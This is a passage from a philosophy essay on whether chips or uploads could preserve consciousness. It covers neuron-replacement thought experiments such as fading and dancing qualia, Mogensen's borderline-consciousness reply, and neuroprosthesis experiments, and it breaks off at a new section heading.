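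Seth considers the question in terms of levels of description. A programmer can ignore the physics of a computer because engineers designed the machine so that its physics would make no difference to the program, but nobody designed the brain that way. Seth describes measures of whether a higher level is "closed", meaning that knowing the details below it would not improve predictions at that level. If the firing of neurons is closed, a substitute could leave out the underlying chemistry. If not, the copy would have to include the chemistry. This approach is helpful because neuroscientists could investigate how much detail a replacement must preserve.

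Seth also argues from energy use. Ordinary software can outlive its machine because another machine can run it with the same results, but this requires constant error correction, which uses power. Brains use very little power, so he infers that any computations they perform are probably "mortal", or inseparable from the tissue that performs them. *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism (2022)* also argues from trade-offs between energy and information. These arguments give good reasons to expect an efficient brain to depend closely on its material, but they don't show that a less efficient device with a bigger power supply couldn't do the same job.

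Electronic circuits can also depend on the physical details of their hardware. Seth describes work by Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on evolution to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting circuits depended on how close their components were to the power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. A copy that followed only the circuit diagram might not have worked. This supports Seth's view that evolved systems are hard to copy, but it also suggests that the difficulty comes from how they developed rather than from being alive. Kleiner's complaint that most of the properties Seth explores may not be unique to living systems seems apt here.

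Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realiser, the physical mechanism that plays the role. In a fragile glass, the role is breaking when struck, and the realiser is whatever feature of its structure makes it break. Functionalists assume that only the role matters for consciousness, but Block objects that the realiser might matter too. One candidate he has suggested is the way nervous systems constantly convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Godfrey-Smith answers that this conversion makes sense as a design, because chemical synapses let a brain rewire itself through experience, but he doesn't see how it would help to explain consciousness.

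Cao and Block both doubt that silicon parts would preserve consciousness, but for different reasons. Cao thinks that biology may be necessary for having the right organisation, which, as she says, is compatible with Chalmers's principle. Block thinks that a system could have the right organisation and still lack something that consciousness needs. If consciousness does depend on what physically realises the organisation, as Block suggests, the principle is false.

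### Electronic parts in living circuits

Experimenters have already connected artificial neurons to living ones. In *Interacting Biological and Electronic Neurons Generate Realistic Oscillatory Rhythms*, Szücs and colleagues (2000) built an analogue electronic neuron that reproduced the firing patterns of cells in the lobster's pyloric circuit, a group of fourteen neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements. They connected it to living cells in both directions through an adjustable artificial synapse. The rhythm of the mixed circuit depended on the strength and sign of the connection. When the researchers isolated some of the living neurons, the normal rhythm broke down, and connecting the electronic neuron restored it.

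The electronic neuron restored the rhythm whether its firing was regular or irregular, so it did not have to match a living cell in every detail for this task. This is some evidence for the kind of stable middle level that Chirimuuta describes. But restoring a stomach rhythm is a modest test, because a substitute could do that and still fail to respond to a hormone or to change with use.

More recent chips match single neurons closely. For *Optimal Solid State Neurons* (2019), Abu-Hassan and colleagues recorded from neurons in the hippocampus and breathing centres of rats, estimated the properties of their ion channels, and built analogue circuits with those properties. The circuits responded almost identically to the living cells across a wide range of injected currents. The comparison covered only electrical responses, which are an important part of a neuron's job, and left out most of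 what the table above lists. The circuits also did not replace neurons in a living brain.

Memory prostheses work with larger groups of cells. The hippocampus, which helps to form memories, passes signals from region CA3 to region CA1. In *A Cortical Neural Prosthesis for Restoring and Enhancing Memory*, Berger and colleagues (2011) recorded both regions while rats remembered which of two levers they had pressed. They fitted a mathematical model that predicted CA1's firing from CA3's. A drug that disrupted transmission in the hippocampus impaired the rats' memory, and electrical pulses patterned on the model's predictions restored their performance.

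Hampson and colleagues (2018) adapted the method for human patients in *Developing a Hippocampal Neural Prosthetic to Facilitate Human Memory Encoding and Recall*. Stimulation based on each patient's own patterns improved short-term memory for pictures by 37 per cent and performance on a later recognition test by about 35 per cent. Roeder and colleagues (2024) used fixed patterns meant to strengthen memories of particular kinds of image. Performance changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, with improvements outnumbering declines by almost two to one. Because the device sometimes makes memory worse, it is far from an exact substitute. The patients also kept their own hippocampus, so the electronics supplemented living tissue instead of replacing it.

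These results fit Cao's optimism about narrow capacities. They count against the claim that electronics can do none of a neuron's work, but they provide little evidence about whether electronics could do all of it. The experiments also tested function, not experience. Nobody knows whether an isolated lobster circuit feels anything, and a patient who remembers more pictures has a living brain that could account for all of her experience.

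### A principle that may apply to no upload

Chalmers considered the objection that no silicon part could do even a single neuron's job, perhaps because no computer could calculate what a neuron does. He saw little evidence for this, and thought that even if it were true, it would not refute his principle, which concerns only isomorphs (systems with the same organisation). If silicon cannot do the job, there are no silicon isomorphs to serve as counterexamples. He said much the same about Searle's suggestion that someone whose neurons were gradually replaced might become paralysed. A paralysed patient would no longer have the original organisation, so the principle would not apply to her.

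The reply is correct, but it makes the principle less useful to people who hope for a conscious copy. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2024) notes that the principle is a conditional, so it can be true even if the laws of nature allow only systems made of neurons, glia and similar cells to be conscious. Someone could sincerely promise a prize to anyone who runs a mile in a minute, even though no one will ever win it. In the same way, every isomorph of a conscious brain could be conscious even if no upload or chip-filled brain could ever be an isomorph.

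A believer in copies might accept a near-isomorph, a copy with nearly the same organisation as the original brain. If exactly the same organisation brings exactly the same experience, we would naturally expect nearly the same organisation to bring nearly the same experience. Godfrey-Smith's remarks about timing give this some support, because he treats an extra millisecond as a real but tiny difference in experience. However, Chalmers's principle doesn't imply it, and small physical changes can have large effects. For example, a modest dose of anaesthetic removes consciousness while leaving nearly all of the brain's structure in place. But it also visibly changes how the patient functions, so a near-isomorph that kept functioning normally would differ from an anaesthetised patient in that respect.

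Some systems may also be conscious without being anything like isomorphs of us. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that the critics have shown exact duplication of human cognition in another material to be unlikely, but deny that this makes other kinds of consciousness unlikely in other materials. They estimate that at least a thousand species with complex communication and cooperation have arisen or will arise in the observable universe, and argue that these species probably differ in their basic chemistry. They think it would be a strange coincidence if only we and the few that share our chemistry were conscious. Their main examples are evolved living things, so the argument bears less directly on a chip. Even if it extended to uploads, someone who wanted a copy with her own kind of experiences could not conclude from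 it that she would get one, because a conscious copy that was not an isomorph might have experiences very unlike hers.

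## Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

If the doubts about chips are wrong and an electronic part can do everything for a brain that a neuron does, a brain rebuilt from such parts would behave like the original. But it might still feel nothing if Block is right that consciousness depends on the mechanism as well as its role. In the best-known argument against this possibility, a conscious human brain has its neurons replaced one at a time.

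The thought experiment grew out of a dispute about whether computers could understand anything. Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program is not enough for understanding, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised neuron replacement in a commentary in the same volume. Two philosophers then took up the idea, Steven Savitt in 1982 and Tom Cuda in *Against Neural Chauvinism* (1985). The roboticist Hans Moravec used it in *Mind Children* (1988), and Searle gave it a gloomier ending in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992).

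In 1995, Chalmers already called the scenario relatively familiar. Kurzweil's argument relied on nobody noticing a change, whereas Chalmers asked what the patient would experience halfway through the surgery.

### The fading qualia argument

Chalmers imagines an all-silicon functional isomorph of himself, which he calls Robot. Its chips affect one another just as his neurons do, so it behaves as he does. He supposes that Robot has no experiences, and argues that this leads to conclusions that are hard to believe:

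1. Suppose that Robot has no experiences.
2. A series of systems connects Chalmers to Robot. Each has slightly more silicon and slightly less neural tissue than the one before, and all have the same fine-grained functional organisation.
3. Chalmers has vivid experiences and Robot has none, so experience must either vanish at a single replacement or fade over many.
4. It is implausible that a single replacement would make vivid experience vanish.
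5. If experience fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational but almost completely wrong about what it is experiencing.
6. It is implausible that such a system could exist.
7. It is therefore implausible that Robot has no experiences.

Chalmers sets the series at a basketball game. Chalmers himself, at the start of the series, sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the fans shouting and has a throbbing headache. Robot, at the other end, behaves the same way but experiences nothing. Halfway between them is a system called Joe. If experience fades, Joe might see pale pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hear a distant rumble instead of a roar, and feel only a slight twinge in his head. But Joe has Chalmers's functional organisation, so he exclaims about the vivid uniforms and may complain about the noise. He also claims to see many shades of red, though a lot of them look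 the same to him.

Experience often fades, as when we fall asleep, but our abilities fade with it. A drowsy person doesn't usually believe that she is wide awake and having intense experiences. Dogs have a poorer experience of colour than we do, and they are also worse at telling colours apart. Joe can still tell apart every shade that Chalmers can, so his experience would have faded while everything else stayed the same.

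Chalmers grants that Joe is logically possible but thinks he is probably not naturally possible, because the conscious beings we know of can generally judge their own experiences fairly well. Since this argument rests on plausibility, a person can still deny that Robot is conscious, but she must then accept an unlikely kind of being or an unlikely kind of natural law. Chalmers compares the scenario to Schrödinger's cat, which seems to be both alive and dead under some interpretations of quantum mechanics. The cat doesn't establish which interpretation is correct, but every interpretation has to account for it, and some do so more plausibly than others.

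The argument looks like the old puzzle about a heap of sand. If taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain must be a heap. That puzzle assumes that one grain never makes a difference, but Chalmers doesn't assume the same about neurons. He allows that experience might pass through every degree from vivid to nothing. He objects that someone partway through the replacement would be so wrong about their own experience. Pointing out that many small changes can add up to a large one therefore doesn't answer him.

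If the argument works for chips, it also works when each neuron is replaced by a tiny person who does its job. Chalmers imagines this case, which leads to a system much like Block's population of China. The workers could then take over one another's tasks and keep written records of each component's state, until a single worker did everything with marks on paper. Chalmers accepts that this system would probably have experiences, though he doesn't expect the worker to share them. Some readers will find this absurd and conclude that one of the premises is false, but they still have to identify which one.

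### Could Joe be so wrong about his own experience?

Searle imagines that, unlike Joe, you know exactly what is happening to you but can't tell anyone. As the silicon spreads through your brain, your conscious experience shrinks and you lose control of your behaviour. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going totally blind, but you hear your own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."

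Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could account for these new thoughts. Your amazement and your wish to cry out would have to correspond to something in it, even if they never affected your behaviour. But the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, when they supported your ordinary beliefs about the game. Searle surely doesn't think the chips are having the new thoughts. And the system as a whole is organised as before, so nothing in its processing matches the change from "Nice basketball game" to "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!"

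This is a good reply to Searle's story. Few people who think consciousness is a biological process would want to avoid it by claiming that beliefs don't depend on anything the brain does. They would do better to accept that Joe believes what Chalmers believes, and that those beliefs are false in Joe's case.

People do sometimes have false beliefs of this sort. In Anton syndrome, patients who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients are no longer fully rational. A person with damaged belief-forming mechanisms might believe anything, including that he is Napoleon. Joe, by contrast, talks sensibly and draws reasonable conclusions, and his cognitive mechanisms work as well as Chalmers's own. Chalmers claims only that a rational being with unimpaired mechanisms could not be so badly mistaken.

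According to Mogensen, Block objected to this answer in 2023. Block says that, on a natural reading, something is badly wrong with Joe, because the processes he uses to examine his own experience are misfiring completely. Chalmers says these processes work as well as Chalmers's own because Joe is his functional isomorph, but that assumes that whether a process is working properly depends only on functional organisation. Block accuses Chalmers of begging the question, because someone who thinks the material matters to consciousness has no reason to grant this assumption.

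A fuel gauge illustrates their disagreement. Suppose someone drains a car's tank and connects a device that sends the gauge the signals a full tank would send, so the needle points to full. A mechanic might say the gauge is working, since each of its parts responds correctly to the signal it receives. The driver might say it isn't, because it no longer shows her how much fuel she has. Chalmers judges Joe's introspection as the mechanic judges the gauge, and Block as the driver does.

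Mogensen finds Block's complaint understandable. He also thinks something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe's case, and would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument. One could try to restate the premise, without mentioning rationality or malfunction, as the observation that in the cases we know, people whose brains have a normal functional organisation are roughly right about the experiences they attend to. This version doesn't beg the question, but all of those people also have brains made of neurons. The same observations therefore support a narrower rule, that people with a normal organisation *and* neurons are roughly right. The broader rule is simpler, which counts for something, but a sceptic about chips can reasonably ask why it should hold for a brain that is half silicon.

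Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, explain how Joe's mistake might come about. They discuss a proposal to test whether chips support consciousness by asking people about their experiences as the chips are installed. Suppose the brain has an introspection module, which gathers information about experiences by sending queries to other regions and reading the signals that come back. Surgeons replace the region that normally hosts the experience of thirst with a chip. If the chip does the region's job, it returns the same signals the living tissue would have. The person then concludes that she still feels thirsty, whether or not she does.

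Udell and Schwitzgebel admit that this is a cartoon of introspection, but they think more realistic accounts would lead to the same result. A sceptic already believes that the fully replaced brain would claim to be conscious when it wasn't, so she should also expect sincere but false reports from the partly replaced brains, especially the later ones, which are built much like it. Replacing the neurons slowly doesn't help, because "Gradualness is no assurance against error." In a draft of his book *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel concludes that the argument from neuron replacement fails. Gradual replacement may be exactly the situation in which we should expect introspection to go wrong, because the causes of the reports would produce them whether or not consciousness continued.

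Chalmers can fairly point out that he never offered Joe's reports as evidence. He also has a reason to treat Joe differently from Robot, since Joe is conscious and has experiences he could get right or wrong, whereas Robot makes false claims but by hypothesis nobody is there to be mistaken. The example of thirst still weakens the argument because it makes Joe's mistake much less mysterious. If the signals that normally inform him about his experience have not changed, his beliefs about it will not change either.

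A defender of Chalmers might object that if a chip with no experience can cause the belief that one is thirsty, then the feeling of thirst seems to contribute nothing to that belief, even in ordinary people. A sceptic would find this hard to accept, but she may not have to. If the feeling of thirst *is* a certain kind of neural activity, then that activity causes the belief in an ordinary person, and the chip causes the same belief in a different way. Similarly, the fact that steam can set off a smoke alarm doesn't show that smoke plays no part when there is a fire.

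There is also some doubt about how well healthy people know their own experience. Schwitzgebel describes a dispute over whether we constantly feel our feet in our shoes or feel them only when we think about them. The dispute is hard to settle because checking may create the feeling, much as opening a refrigerator turns on its light. If people are alike, one side must be wrong about ordinary experience without being ill or irrational. But this dispute concerns experiences at the edge of attention. Joe would be wrong about a headache and a crowd he was attending to, and ordinary life offers no clear example of such a mistake.

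### Could experience vanish at one replacement?

A sceptic who finds the mistaken Joe too strange might say instead that experience stays vivid until one replacement ends it. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe. Surgeons could then turn a whole field of experience off and on by switching one neuron for a chip and back again. It also seems arbitrary that experience should end when half the neurons have been replaced rather than three-quarters. And if surgeons replaced the crucial neuron in stages, a few molecules would make the difference between vividly experiencing a basketball game and experiencing nothing at all. Chalmers says a law with such a jump would be unlike any other fundamental law we know.

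Mogensen doubts that the blinking is so strange. Some researchers think ordinary consciousness consists of separate frames with gaps between them. If so, we wouldn't notice the gaps, because we wouldn't be conscious during them. This makes the blinking easier to accept, but it doesn't explain why one particular neuron should cause it.

The philosophers Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez tried to explain this in 2024, in a paper that Mogensen discusses. They let *H* stand for how vivid an experience is, and let *L* depend on the number of active neurons. They then imagine that vividness changes over time according to the equation

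dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

The vividness settles where the right-hand side is zero. One such value is *H* = 0, meaning no experience. When *L* is 0, another is *H* = 1. This higher value falls to about 0.85 when *L* is −0.2 and about 0.71 when *L* is −0.25. If *L* drops below −0.25, the higher value no longer exists, and the vividness can settle only at zero. Losing a single neuron could push *L* below −0.25.

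This shows that a smooth law could make experience collapse after a very small change in the brain. But Mogensen points out that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. Vividness also passes through every value below 0.71 on its way to zero, and unless we add an assumption about the units of time, this could take a millisecond or an hour. Experience would therefore still fade, and for a while the subject would be in Joe's position. Chalmers made much the same point about such equations in 1995.

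### Neither conscious nor unconscious

Mogensen himself replies that somewhere in the series it becomes indeterminate whether the subject is conscious. He compares the series to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace tiny pieces of it with gold without changing its shape. The statue is clearly a bronze of Aristotle at the start and clearly isn't at the end. At some stage in between, it is indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of some other philosopher or a fainter bronze of Aristotle.

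A biological theorist can describe the replaced brain in the same way. Suppose that the experience of watching the game is a certain pattern of *brain* activity. The pattern stays the same as the chips go in, because every system in the series has the same organisation. But it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is one of brain activity, since nobody can say exactly how much of a brain must be neural tissue. In the middle of the series, it is therefore indeterminate whether the subject has the original vivid experience, but definitely false that he has any other experience, such as a faded one.

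Mogensen makes this more precise with a theory on which statements can be true to different degrees. We can draw an exact boundary for a vague word like "brain" in many equally acceptable places, and a statement is truer when it holds under more of these boundaries. Suppose, for illustration, that we could reasonably draw the boundary anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent of neurons replaced. When 40 per cent have been replaced, the system is still a brain under three-quarters of the acceptable boundaries.

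| Neurons replaced | "He has the original vivid experience" | "He has a faded experience" | "He has no experience" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The falling numbers in the second column measure how true it is that he has the original experience, not how vivid that experience is. The third column stays at zero because no acceptable boundary gives him a faded experience. With a hundred billion neurons, each replacement in the middle of the series lowers the number in the second column by one part in forty billion. We can't truthfully say of any particular neuron that replacing it ended the experience.

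On this account, it isn't definitely true that Joe is conscious, so he no longer counts as a conscious being who is wrong about his experience. If he insists that he is definitely conscious, he is mistaken. Mogensen doesn't find this mistake especially troubling, since anyone who thinks Robot has no experiences already expects Robot to make such false claims. The mistake also doesn't break any rule we have observed in conscious beings, because we have no undisputed borderline cases to observe.

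Mogensen acknowledges an awkward feature of the reply. Wherever we draw the boundary, some replacement takes the system across it. So on the theory he uses, it is true that *some* replacement ends the experience, though it is not true of any particular one. Some philosophers also hold that vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover, in which case replacing one particular neuron would end the experience.

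Mogensen thinks a biological theorist could accept even this. He imagines writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter until there is no sentence on the page, but the socks it describes never get paler. In the same way, brain activity might become a poorer and poorer carrier of experience while the colours and sounds it represents stay as vivid as ever. Joe would then have little chance of noticing a difference, since people mostly learn about their experiences by attending to what those experiences represent. Someone who tries to examine her experience of a blue sky, for example, ends up attending to the blue of the sky.

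How convincing this argument is depends partly on whether one thinks experience is itself a kind of brain activity. If it is, it ends where that activity ends, and no further law of nature has to contain a jump. Chalmers believes instead that experience is something over and above brain activity. In that case a law must connect the two, and a jump in that law is as odd as he says.

### Can consciousness have borderline cases?

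Mogensen's main reply needs two assumptions, one of which is that it can be indeterminate whether something is conscious. Many philosophers reject this, including, according to Mogensen, Chalmers, Colin McGinn, Michael Tye and Searle. Searle therefore couldn't use this reply to defend his own biological view. Their intuition is easy to share. A headache may be very faint, but it seems that either someone feels it or nobody does. Whether Joe's head hurts doesn't seem to depend on how people use the word "brain", whereas a statue can be a borderline bronze because we never decided exactly what the word "bronze" covers.

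Mogensen answers that philosophers have offered few explicit arguments for this intuition, and that those arguments face serious difficulties. He also argues that humans descend from single-celled organisms through billions of years of small changes, and that it seems incredible that some parent was entirely unconscious while its offspring was conscious. Someone who rejects borderline cases could avoid such a boundary by saying that everything is conscious or that nothing is, but few people want to say either. Trying to imagine a borderline case from the inside doesn't help much, because anything we imagine that way will already be an experience.

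Mogensen also thinks that Chalmers would come close to begging the question by simply assuming that consciousness has sharp boundaries. If consciousness is a kind of brain activity, and the boundaries of brain activity are vague, we should expect the boundaries of consciousness to be vague too. He thinks much the same is true of almost any mainstream theory of the physical basis of consciousness. This is a fair reply to an opponent who relies only on the intuition of sharp boundaries, but someone who holds no particular theory of consciousness may still reasonably give that intuition some weight as evidence.

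### What if the visual neurons go first?

The other assumption concerns the order of replacement. Mogensen's story is easiest to accept if surgeons choose neurons at random. Suppose instead that they start with all the neurons that carry visual information and leave the rest of the brain alone. A biological theorist would expect Joe to lose his visual experience and keep everything else. He would still hear the crowd and feel his headache, but he would be blind and wouldn't know it. Chalmers finds this kind of mistake very implausible, and calling Joe a borderline case no longer helps, because he would definitely be conscious.

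To avoid this result, Mogensen assumes that conscious brain activity is holistic. The activity that carries the sound of the crowd produces an experience only as part of a larger pattern of brain activity that ties together sight, sound, pain and everything else the person is experiencing. After surgeons replace the visual neurons, that larger pattern continues with some silicon in it. On this assumption, Joe can't lose his visual experience and still hear the crowd. He has the whole original experience if the larger pattern still counts as brain activity, and none of it if it doesn't. If that is indeterminate, so is whether he has the experience.

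People who lose their sight through injury can still hear. Mogensen explains that the larger pattern no longer contains visual information in these people, but it still does in Joe because the chips supply it.

If Joe's brain still counts as a brain after surgeons have replaced its visual neurons with chips, he sees the red uniforms as vividly as ever, although the chips are doing the visual work. This assumption implies that silicon can support part of a conscious experience, as long as enough of the surrounding system is biological. A biological theorist who believes that chips could never contribute to experience can't use this defence.

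Holism has some independent support. It would explain why a person's sights, sounds and feelings at a given moment seem to belong to a single experience. It also fits the theory that a brain state becomes conscious when the brain makes its information widely available. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene defends that theory but sees no reason why a simulation couldn't be conscious. Chalmers accepts holism, with some reservations, so he can't easily object to Mogensen's use of it.

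The neuroscientist Victor Lamme has a rival theory in which activity in a small region at the back of the brain can be enough for a visual experience. If that is right, holism is probably false, and Mogensen loses his answer to the case of the visual neurons. But such local activity need not be available to the parts of the brain that report on experience, so healthy people could have experiences they can't report, and it would be less surprising if Joe was wrong about his. Block accepts a theory much like Lamme's, and he rejects Chalmers's assumption about how well we know our own experience. Chalmers would therefore need another reason to reject holism, and Mogensen allows that there may be one.

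Mogensen is less sure of holism than of borderline consciousness. In his 2024 working paper, he called the need for holism the greatest weakness of his reply and said he went back and forth on whether he could believe it. In the published 2025 version, he says that one can reject holism without begging the question against biological theories, but that it is very hard to reject vague boundaries without doing so.

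### Less experience of the same kind

In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that replacement might change the *quantity* of experience without changing its quality. Mogensen discusses this idea because it sounds like his own. On Bostrom's view, Joe sees the same bright red as Chalmers and has the same throbbing headache, but there is less of this experience, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do. So Joe is right when he says that the uniforms look vivid. Bostrom's proposal differs from Mogensen's because it implies that Joe is definitely conscious.

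Mogensen objects that we also need to know what happens in the rest of the series. Suppose the quantity of experience falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.1, while its quality stays the same. If some experience remains after the last neuron is replaced, Robot is conscious, as Chalmers concludes. If the quantity reaches zero, the subject sees bright red until the end and then sees nothing, which Mogensen counts as sudden disappearance. Bostrom might answer that losing the last tiny amount is only a small change in quantity. But he didn't dispute Chalmers's rejection of sudden disappearance, and he would have to explain why such a small change can remove an entire vivid scene.

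### How much the argument supports

The argument makes it somewhat harder to claim that a brain with the right organisation would feel nothing because it was made of chips. Anyone who claims this has to accept that a conscious being can be thoroughly wrong about his own headache, that replacing a single neuron can end a vivid experience, or that borderline consciousness is possible and holism is true. None of these is absurd, but people rarely have them in mind when they say that silicon is obviously the wrong material.

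How much the argument should change someone's mind depends on what she already believes. Someone convinced that experience is a kind of brain activity can explain why Joe would be mistaken without giving up much. Someone with no settled view has more reason to be persuaded, since the series begins with a brain that is certainly conscious and no stage stands out as the point where consciousness would stop. Mogensen claims to have weakened the argument, not refuted it. He thinks we should therefore be less confident that systems made of very different materials can be conscious, and says that how much less depends on how plausible we find his two assumptions.

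Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that Robot has experiences of some kind. Chalmers points out that Robot might vividly experience blue where he vividly experiences red. The systems in between could then have vivid experiences too, and they would be right when they claimed to see bright colours and fine distinctions between them.

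## Switching between neurons and chips, in thought and in proposed tests

If Robot has vivid experiences but sees blue where the original saw red, replacing someone's neurons would leave her conscious but change how everything looked to her. Chalmers designed another thought experiment, called dancing qualia, to rule this out. In it, surgeons install a switch that moves the work of part of the brain from neurons to chips and back, instead of replacing that part permanently.

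### The dancing qualia argument

Suppose Chalmers is looking at a red apple, and his all-silicon isomorph sees the same apple as blue. Replacing a tenth of his brain at a time would turn him into the isomorph in ten stages. Red and blue are too far apart for the colour to change unnoticeably at every stage. If they are, say, a hundred just noticeable differences apart (the smallest differences a person can detect), the colour must shift by ten or more of them in at least one stage. So two neighbouring systems in the series see the apple in noticeably different colours, although at most a tenth of the brain differs between them.

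Chalmers imagines that he is one of these neighbours and calls the other Bill. He supposes that Bill sees blue, though any noticeable difference would do. Bill has chips in one small region where Chalmers has neurons, and the two are otherwise alike. Surgeons put a copy of Bill's silicon circuit into Chalmers's head as a backup. It receives the same signals as the neurons it copies, so the two circuits stay in corresponding states. The switch determines which one affects the rest of the brain.

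Before anyone flips the switch, Chalmers sees red, because the idle circuit has no effect on his brain. After the flip, he is just like Bill except for some disconnected neurons, so he sees blue. If someone flips the switch back and forth, his experience alternates between red and blue.

But he notices nothing. The silicon circuit does exactly what the neurons would have done, so the rest of his brain works as it would have if nobody had touched the switch. He doesn't gasp or look more closely at the apple. He also doesn't think that something odd has happened, unless thoughts can change without any change in how the brain is working. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a rational person could pay full attention to an apple and miss its change from red to blue, so he concludes that the isomorph sees red too.

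One can also use the switch to argue that the isomorph has experiences at all. If experience disappeared over the ten stages, two neighbouring stages would differ markedly in how vivid it was, and flipping the switch between them would make the patient's experience dim and brighten without his noticing. In 1995 Chalmers thought this made a stronger case than the fading qualia argument, because the patient would fail to notice such a sudden and striking change. Mogensen notes that the patient is supposed to be conscious throughout, so gaps in consciousness wouldn't explain this failure.

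Chalmers also points out that the molecules in a brain are always changing in ways that leave its functional organisation alone. If such changes could alter experience, our own experience of colour might be changing right now. We assume it isn't because we think we would notice, but anyone who accepts dancing qualia can no longer assume that. This is a problem for a sceptic who says only that the material matters, but less so for one who can say which property of it matters. For example, replacing one protein molecule with another preserves the conversion between electrical and chemical signals that Block mentions, whereas replacing a neuron with a chip may not.

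### What the argument leaves open

The replaced region has to be small because the patient must remain the same person. If the switch controlled half the brain, one could say that flipping it created a new person, and it wouldn't be strange for that person to notice no change. Chalmers thinks a fifth or a quarter of the brain might still be small enough.

With ten stages, however, a difference of fewer than ten just noticeable steps could be divided so that nobody would notice it at any single stage. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an isomorph who sees a slightly darker red. Chalmers answers that such a slight difference would hardly matter, and that it would be odd if small inversions were possible but large ones weren't. His best answer is that colour experience probably depends mainly on a small area of the visual cortex. Surgeons could switch that whole area at once and still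 replace much less than a tenth of the brain, so even a mild difference would have to appear all at once.

Someone might also suggest that a person's experience can change unnoticed when she isn't attending to it. A red shape at the edge of her vision might turn green while she was reading. Chalmers finds this unattractive, because experience would then depend on functional organisation when she attended to it and on something else when she didn't. The shape would presumably turn red again as soon as she looked at it.

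A circuit that runs much faster or slower than the neurons around it can't simply replace some of them. Chalmers would slow down or speed up one of the systems before running the experiment. That leaves only the possibility that a change of speed by itself turns an experience of red into one of blue, which he finds arbitrary. It is less arbitrary if Godfrey-Smith is right that experience depends partly on the brain's electrical rhythms, since slowing a brain down would change the frequency of those rhythms.

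The switch can't change a person's history either. If someone born in the northern hemisphere saw red where a physically identical twin born in the southern hemisphere saw green, Chalmers says, the distant past would have to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the person's body or surroundings. Few people who doubt that chips can be conscious would want to rely on such an effect.

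Mogensen's idea that consciousness has borderline cases leaves a larger gap. Suppose again that it is indeterminate whether a patient is conscious when between 30 and 70 per cent of his neurons have been replaced. A switch that controls a tenth of the brain can't take him from definitely having a vivid experience to definitely having none, because it would have to control 40 per cent, which is more than Chalmers allows. If the borderline region were narrower, a small switch could cross it, but the system on the far side would have no experience, so it wouldn't be a conscious being that had failed to notice something. This defence works only for someone who thinks Robot is unconscious, not for someone who thinks Robot is conscious and sees blue.

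### Noticing a change requires a memory

In *Let's Dance!* (1998), van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. In their version of the story, a switch connects either Bob's own visual cortex or a silicon duplicate to the rest of his brain. They call him CarboBob when his own cortex is connected and SiliBob when the duplicate is. CarboBob sees a red apple, and after someone flips the switch, SiliBob sees a blue one. The experience has changed, but it doesn't follow that SiliBob, or anybody else, experiences the change.

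Van Heuveln and colleagues advise against relying on an answer to whether CarboBob and SiliBob are two people, because they think it is as reasonable to tell people apart by their physical make-up as by their functional organisation. They prefer to ask whether the newly connected system experiences any change.

They think it doesn't, because noticing a change requires remembering how things looked before. When SiliBob recalls the apple, his brain reconstructs the experience rather than retrieving a stored sample of red, and it does so partly with the same mechanisms in the visual cortex that produced the experience in the first place. SiliBob's visual cortex is silicon, which the sceptic assumes produces blue. He therefore both sees and remembers a blue apple, and sensibly concludes that its colour hasn't changed.

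Van Heuveln and colleagues also imagine a machine that instantly replaces Bob's whole brain with a silicon copy. The new brain would be in the same condition if the old one had never existed, so they see no reason for it to notice a difference. They think the same is true when the switch affects only the visual cortex.

Chalmers replied that he had made the replaced region small, which could be 5 per cent of the brain or less, so that the same person would plausibly be present throughout. He agrees that this person couldn't notice the change. His point is that one person's experience would have changed dramatically without that person noticing.

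This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that there are two people, but it doesn't address the point about memory. If Bob remembers the apple as blue, we should expect him not to notice a change, even if he is the same man throughout. Switching the whole colour area at once, as Chalmers suggests for mild differences, would make this problem worse, because that area is likely to include whatever Bob uses to recall colours. Even if a memory of red survived elsewhere in his brain, Bob would need a signal from his visual cortex to compare it with what he now sees, and that signal is the same whichever circuit sends it.

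In a related complaint, Schwitzgebel compares the switched patient to a brain in a vat, which can't tell that the world outside is quite different because it receives the signals it would get from an ordinary world. In both stories, someone has arranged things so that the usual way of detecting a difference can't work, so it isn't surprising that the victim fails to detect it.

He also points out that people sometimes miss large changes in ordinary life. Someone talking to a stranger may be briefly interrupted, then continue the conversation with a different person without noticing. This is less extreme than missing a change from red to blue, and many such failures happen because people are attending to something else. A defender of Chalmers can add that anyone could spot the new stranger if told to watch for one, whereas no warning would help the switched patient. These cases make the patient's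 failure somewhat easier to believe, but they aren't examples of it.

According to Mogensen, Chalmers had changed his mind by 2010 and thought the fading qualia argument was the stronger of the two. The problem of memory would be a good reason to agree with him. The switched patient has to compare what he sees with what he saw before, while Joe only has to judge the headache he has now, so a false memory can't explain Joe's mistake. But someone who gives up the dancing qualia argument needs another reason to think that a copy's experiences would have the same quality as the original's.

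### Trying it on a person

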